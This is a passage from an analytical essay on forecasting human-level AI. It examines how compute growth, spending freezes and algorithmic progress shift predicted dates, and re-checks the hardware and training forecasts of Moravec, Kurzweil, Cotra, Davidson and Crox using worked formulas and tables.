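Algorithms improve when researchers run experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ determines how much faster research goes with more compute, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times that of E. Suppose also that training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute. Because both the horizon and compute have grown at constant rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that F is a power law, which gives

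growth rate of Y = constant × growth rate of compute.

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. As a check, the researchers compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, with a similar slope for both families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers acknowledge that two families are too few to settle the question.

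The forecast uses OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as before. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

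These dates may be too late, even if the theory is right. *AI Futures* notes that time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, the progress that Whitfill and colleagues expected by 2029 would come by about late 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins, so the slowdown would not delay the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI Futures*, doubts that the faster pace will last. He suspects that it came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute, its share of compute can't rise much further, and it can grow only as fast as the total.

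The theory also assumes that compute, rather than researchers, limits algorithmic progress. That rules out an acceleration in which AI systems do the research and improve their own software without more hardware. If these systems could make up for scarce compute, a spending freeze would cause a shorter delay.

### Closing a gap of three orders of magnitude

The effect of a freeze is easiest to see in physical compute alone. Suppose human-level AI takes 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest run so far. At 4.5-fold growth, within the range of Epoch AI's estimates for recent years, compute gains 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, and the wait is

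3 / 0.65 = 4.6 years.

Even if growth were only 2.8-fold, the bottom of the range Epoch AI gives when it includes the AlphaGo models, the wait would be 6.7 years. If spending stops growing today and runs stop getting longer, only price-performance is left. At 1.4-fold a year, it gains 0.146 orders of magnitude, and the wait is

3 / 0.146 = 20.5 years.

A complete freeze starting immediately is unlikely. If growth continues for s years and the budget then stays constant, the formula becomes

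T = (G − b × s) / p,

where G is the gap and b is the growth from higher spending and longer runs, here about 0.51 orders of magnitude a year.

| Years before the budget stops growing | Total wait in years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 6.6 |
| Keeps growing until the gap closes | 4.6 |

Each extra year of spending growth brings the forecast date forward by about three and a half years. Davidson expects world spending on compute to double every three years. If the budget kept doubling at that rate after the initial freeze date, the total wait would be about 12 years instead of 20.5.

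Better algorithms shorten all of these waits, but how much depends on whether algorithmic progress itself requires growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this progress multiplies effective compute by about 3.5 each year. The results below are for a gap of three orders of magnitude in effective compute.

| Algorithmic progress | Wait with growing budget | Wait with frozen budget |
|---|---|---|
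| None | 4.6 years | 20.5 years |
| 3.5-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 3.5-fold a year now, but slows in proportion to compute | 2.5 years | 11 years |

Freezing the budget delays human-level AI by less than two years if algorithms keep improving at the same rate, but by almost nine if their progress slows with compute. In most *AI Futures* simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards human-level AI, so the uncertainty about algorithms matters at least as much as the exact spending path.

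Price-performance may not keep improving at 1.4-fold a year either. Davidson estimates that cumulative spending on hardware research grows by 5% a year, and that it must double twice for FLOP per dollar to improve 1,000-fold, or about ten doublings. If chipmakers kept their yearly research budgets constant, those two doublings of spending would take 60 years. Chipmakers might still raise their budgets because they also sell chips for other purposes, but much weaker demand from AI developers would give them less reason to.

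Once spending reaches a ceiling, Moravec's assumption of a constant budget becomes reasonable again, but with a budget many millions of times larger. A forecaster then has to choose the ceiling, as Moravec had to choose a price for his computer. If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, a training run limited to $20 billion reaches a given amount of compute almost 12 years later than one limited to $1 trillion.

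## How much of the forecasts' error came from the budget assumption?

Moravec's fixed budget of $1,000 delayed his hardware date by up to 30 years, but it probably made his forecast of human-level AI more accurate. He counted the computing power needed to run an AI but not the much larger amount of computation needed to train one, so correcting only the budget would have given a date decades too early. Cotra included both training and a growing budget. Her date now looks late mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she expected.

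### When could people afford the hardware?

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010. The Virginia Tech cluster of 2004 cost about $6 million and passed that speed on a benchmark, so at his price trend $10 million would have bought the same speed in about 2003. No human-level AI followed, though people still dispute whether he expected it by 2010.

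As Moravec pointed out in 2004, robotics researchers couldn't use the few supercomputers that were this fast. The robotics company Seegrid was building self-navigating vehicles with about 10^9 operations per second on board, which by his numbers is the brainpower of a guppy. This partly excuses the forecast, since hardly anyone had tried to build an AI on $10 million of hardware. The excuse was weaker by 2015, when computing at Moravec's higher estimate for the brain cost $3 an hour. Grace reasoned that if people were sure they had passed brain-equivalent hardware without anything notable happening, they could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important.

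The $1,000 dates are harder to check because the published prices measure different things. Grace put the price of 10^9 FLOP/s at about $3 in 2015, while Moravec's graph, extended to that year, gives about $1. The estimates also use Grace's price trend, Kurzweil's chart up to 2023 and Carlsmith's price for the V100 chip in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, slightly faster than the earlier 1.4-fold.

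The last column of the table extends these prices to find the year when each budget buys the target speed. Both 2003 dates come from the Virginia Tech cluster. Two rows use the larger budgets from the earlier recalculation of Moravec's 1998 forecast.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Budget | Predicted date | Estimated actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | Before 2010 | 2003 |
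| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | By 2030 | 2017–2021 |
| Moravec, 1998, recalculated | 10^14 | $100 million | 2000–2002 | 2003 |
| Moravec, 1998, recalculated | 10^14 | $1 million | 2007–2012 | 2011–2013 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 2022–2026 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2020–2025 | 2031–2038 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 | $1 million | 2019 or 2042 | 2027–2032 |

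Moravec's price forecasts have been fairly accurate. The later dates in the recalculated rows, which assume that computers double in power every 18 months, are within about a year of the estimates. Doubling every year, the rate he saw in the late 1990s, would have been too optimistic.

Kurzweil's hardware date was about a decade or more too early, even though he assumed a budget of only $1,000. At the prices in the table, $1 million would have bought his 10^16 calculations per second between 2017 and 2021, close to the date he gave for a personal computer. A larger budget would have made his hardware forecast even earlier, so the fixed budget can't explain this error. He was too optimistic about prices, and he counted idle computers that other people had paid for.

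These results depend on how speed is measured. The estimates for $1,000 mostly use the top speed of chips doing the simple arithmetic of neural networks, whereas Moravec counted instructions on ordinary processors. By Grace's conversion, his 10^13 and 10^14 instructions per second correspond to about 4 × 10^12 and 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which would make the actual dates two to four years earlier. The dates are later if the $1,000 has to buy an ordinary home computer, because Moravec thought in 2009 that such a machine would take another 20 or 30 years to reach 10^14 instructions per second, which means 2029 at the earliest. FLOP/s is the more useful measure for judging the forecasts today, since developers train and run AI on chips built for neural-network arithmetic.

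### Two errors in opposite directions

Assuming a fixed budget made the old forecasts' hardware dates too late, because a buyer with more money can afford a given computer sooner. It doesn't follow that the forecasts put the arrival of AI too late, because Moravec's hardware requirement was also too low, which pushed his forecast earlier.

To see the size of both errors, take his 1998 forecast with an 18-month doubling time, which gives 2027. Now suppose that human-level AI takes a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, and that the developer wants to finish in 90 days. The hardware then has to perform

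10^27 / (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) = 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s,

or 1.3 million times the speed Moravec asked for. The table gives the crossing date for both requirements, ignoring the difference between instructions and FLOP.

| Money for hardware | Run a brain-equivalent AI at 10^14 FLOP/s | Train it with 10^27 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2027 | 2057 |
| $1 million | 2012 | 2042 |
| $1 billion | 1997 | 2027 |

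Raising the budget to $1 billion moves Moravec's forecast 30 years earlier, from 2027 to 1997. Adding training to the computing requirement instead moves it 30 years later, to 2057. Moravec's budget and requirement were each wrong by a factor of about a million, but the errors cancel, so correcting both returns the date to 2027.

The match is this close only because of the training requirement in the example. If training takes 10^30 FLOP, a $1 billion computer isn't enough until 2042, and if it takes 10^25, the date is 2017. In general, if the forecast understates the requirement by r orders of magnitude and the budget by m orders, the corrected date is

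(r − m) / p years later,

where p is again the yearly growth of price-performance. Nobody knows r for human-level AI, but r and m have the same sign for any plausible training run, so the errors always offset each other to some extent.

The balance is similar for real training runs. Grok 4's training took an estimated 640,000 times the computation that a machine running at 10^14 FLOP/s performs in 90 days. The hardware for a run that size costs roughly $8.5 billion, or 8.5 million times Moravec's budget. The computing requirement was therefore too low by 5.8 orders of magnitude and the budget by 6.9. Servers, networking and chips that run below their top speed explain much of the difference between the two.

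Moravec's training plan would not have changed his forecast date, because a manufacturer could buy the $1 million factory computer in the same year that a robot's computer cost $1,000. In 90 days, the factory computer would perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the computation used to train GPT-3 but only about 1/640 of that used to train Grok 4.

The example treats the requirement as fixed, although it depends on the algorithms. Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay disagreed about how far computing power can replace better methods. Carl Shulman argued that forecasters should focus mostly on computing power, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that more computing power would make old methods competitive, and asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the standard search method of older chess programs,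 could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in computing power.

Mark Xu answered that each algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and that returns diminish steeply beyond it. Better algorithms, in his view, mostly extend the range. If he is right, someone who spent $1 billion on a computer in 1997 would soon have reached the end of the range for the algorithms of the time. A requirement of 10^27 FLOP would apply only once researchers had found methods that could use that much computation. This is another reason to think that assuming a larger budget, and changing nothing else, would have misled Moravec.

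His 1988 forecasts support the same conclusion. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, for example, the $1,000 date would be exactly right, but anyone who had relied on the $10 million date would have expected it at least 20 years too early.

### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Errors don't cancel this way in forecasts that include training and let budgets grow, so mistakes in their growth rates directly change the predicted date. In 2025 John Crox tested Davidson's model with newer data, and Astral Codex Ten later used his work to judge Cotra's forecast as well. Davidson's published median was 2043, but the interactive version of his model gave about 2040 for AI that can automate the whole economy.

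Crox first replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's. The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. In Epoch AI's data it was growing about 12-fold a year, with physical compute growing four- to fivefold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient. The new rates moved the model's forecast date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox then changed the assumed present level of automation. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and that the largest of them had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so Crox's estimates lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. With both changes, the model's forecast was late 2028.

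The headline date of about 2030 is an average over three scenarios. In the central one, AI automates everything in 2027 or 2028, even though Crox assumed that growth in compute and algorithms would gradually slow. An aggressive scenario with no slowdown gives 2026, and a conservative one gives the mid-2030s.

How much of the shift comes from growth rates depends on the order of the changes, as it did for budgets that start too low and grow too slowly. Changing the growth rates first moves the forecast five to six years earlier. When Crox changed only the level of automation, the model gave 2032, so changing the growth rates after that moves the forecast only another three to four years earlier. He attributes about half of the shift to growth, which fits better with changing the growth rates first.

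Measured in orders of magnitude, higher spending accounts for less than a fifth of the difference between 2.5-fold and 12-fold growth in effective compute, while better algorithms account for more than half. In the original settings, spending on the largest training run initially grows about 1.9-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Crox. Spending matters more later. In the original settings, the share of the world's computing that goes to training reaches a cap in about 2029, after which physical compute grows only about 25% a year.

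The lower requirement is unrelated to money and is the less certain of the two changes. Crox relied on tests by METR and on interviews with researchers. In the tests, AI systems scored as well as human researchers who had worked for about four hours. The researchers he cited disagreed about how soon AI would automate much of their work. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence and that a true value of 0.25% or 15% would change the results substantially.

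Crox's dollar figures were too low, at least for data centres. In his central scenario, developers train the best AI of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build, but Amazon's New Carlisle site alone has already cost $35 billion. He later agreed that data centres would very likely be more expensive than he had assumed. He also accepted that the model can't show whether the whole programme is affordable, because a single training run is only a small part of a developer's computing spending. The error has little effect on his forecast date, though, because developers were willing to spend more than his scenario required.

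### Was Cotra right about spending?

In 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked why Cotra's forecast was so late when so many of its assumptions had proved right. He compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson expected with Epoch AI's measurements. His table multiplies spending, computation per dollar and the length of training runs to get physical compute, then multiplies this by algorithmic progress to get effective compute. He concluded that both forecasters were close on spending and prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting efficiency to improve by about 30% a year when it actually tripled each year.

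Alexander and Crox give slightly different totals for growth in effective compute. Both use threefold progress in algorithms, but Alexander combines it with 3.6-fold growth in physical compute to get 10.7-fold, while Crox combines it with fourfold growth to get 12-fold.

They disagree more about what the forecasters expected. Crox put the growth in Davidson's original settings at 2.5-fold a year, but Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold. This is probably a slip, since 3.6 is also his figure for Epoch AI's physical compute. Cotra's own inputs from 2025 on, with spending doubling every two years and prices halving every two and a half, give

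1.41 × 1.32 × 1.3 = 2.4-fold a year,

close to Crox's figure. The difference adds up quickly. After five years, a forecast of 3.6-fold growth is too low by a factor of about 230 if the true rate is 10.7. A forecast of 2.5-fold growth is too low by a factor of about 2,500 if the true rate is 12.

Cotra's forecast of how fast spending would grow after 2025 was not close. She had it doubling every two years, which is growth of 1.4-fold a year, or 5.7-fold over five years. At Crox's rate of 2.5-fold a year, spending grows 98-fold in five years. Nobody can yet check the whole period she forecast, but spending had grown about 2.4-fold a year up to 2023, and developers' computing bills have grown quickly since.

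Alexander's verdict fits the level of spending much better. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, about 2.4 times the estimate for Grok 4. She also expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, about a third of what Grok 4's developer seems to have got for it. Her forecast of physical compute was therefore

$1 billion × 4 × 10^17 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP,

against an estimated 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. That is remarkably accurate for a five-year forecast of something that was growing several-fold a year, even if two errors had to offset each other to make it so.

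According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson ignored the growing length of training runs. But "willingness to spend" in Cotra's forecast covers all the computation in a run, so longer runs are a separate factor only if spending means the purchase price of the hardware. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, and longer runs than that would not make economic sense. Developers would then need to buy chips faster to keep physical compute growing at the same rate.

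### What the spending error does to Cotra's date

The simplified version of Cotra's model can show how much her assumption of slow spending growth matters. In 2025, the computation that $1 billion buys is 9.2 orders of magnitude short of her median requirement. With her inputs, this gap closes by 2052. The scenarios in the table differ from hers only from 2025 on, and they keep her ceiling on spending.

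| Change to Cotra's inputs | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2052 |
| Spending grows 2.5-fold a year up to the ceiling | 2052 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient each year | 2037 |
| Both | 2036 |

Faster spending alone doesn't change the median date of 2052. Spending reaches the ceiling in about 2031 instead of 2042, but by 2052 the budget is the same either way. Faster spending does move the date for a 10% chance, from 2031 to about 2029. Faster algorithms bring the median forward by 15 years, because they keep reducing the computing requirement after spending has levelled off.

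Cotra's forecast also missed some of the algorithmic progress made by 2025. Efficiency that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, compared with about fourfold at 30% a year. Including the missed progress brings the median to 2035 with her spending path and 2033 with the faster one. Freezing the budget at $1 billion would give 2037, only four years later than the fastest-growing budget, whereas on Cotra's own inputs the freeze delays the median by 11 years.

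Alexander was therefore right that algorithms explain most of the error in Cotra's median date, although her forecast of spending growth was worse than he suggests. The calculation favours this conclusion by ignoring the limits she set on total algorithmic improvement and by assuming that algorithms improve at the same speed regardless of spending. If algorithmic progress depends on a growing supply of computing for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues argue, larger budgets produced some of the gain in the third row of the table.

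### Why Cotra expected slower algorithms

In the OpenAI study of image classifiers that Cotra relied on, the best model of 2019 matched AlexNet with about 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, but this adjustment accounts for less than a third of her error, measured in orders of magnitude. With the study's figure unchanged, she would still have forecast that algorithms would improve only about 13-fold in five years, far short of 243-fold.

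Alexander blames the task. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019. Chess shows the same effect. Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern algorithms would have won that championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. But software looks much more important if the target is the playing strength of 2015, because the old program couldn't reach it at any realistic scale.

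Threefold progress is a rough estimate. Crox mentions critics who think Epoch AI wrongly counts tricks for running existing models more cheaply as progress in training larger ones. He also mentions an argument that the figure is too low, because some new designs outperform old ones only at large scale. His conservative scenario assumes 1.5-fold progress a year, only slightly more than Cotra expected.

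David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's essay, also found a problem with Cotra's starting point. In a passage that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, Schneider-Joseph notes that Cotra judged the algorithms of 2020 to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one order. Her reference points included how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of them had little to do with machine learning and would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

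With Cotra's inputs, an error of one order of magnitude in this estimate moves her median date by about four years. But an estimate that would have been the same in 2000 and 2020 leaves out whatever researchers learned in between. Over 20 years, progress adds up to 2.3 orders of magnitude at 30% a year, or 9.5 at a threefold gain each year. The larger figure slightly exceeds the gap between the computation $1 billion would buy in 2025 and her median requirement.
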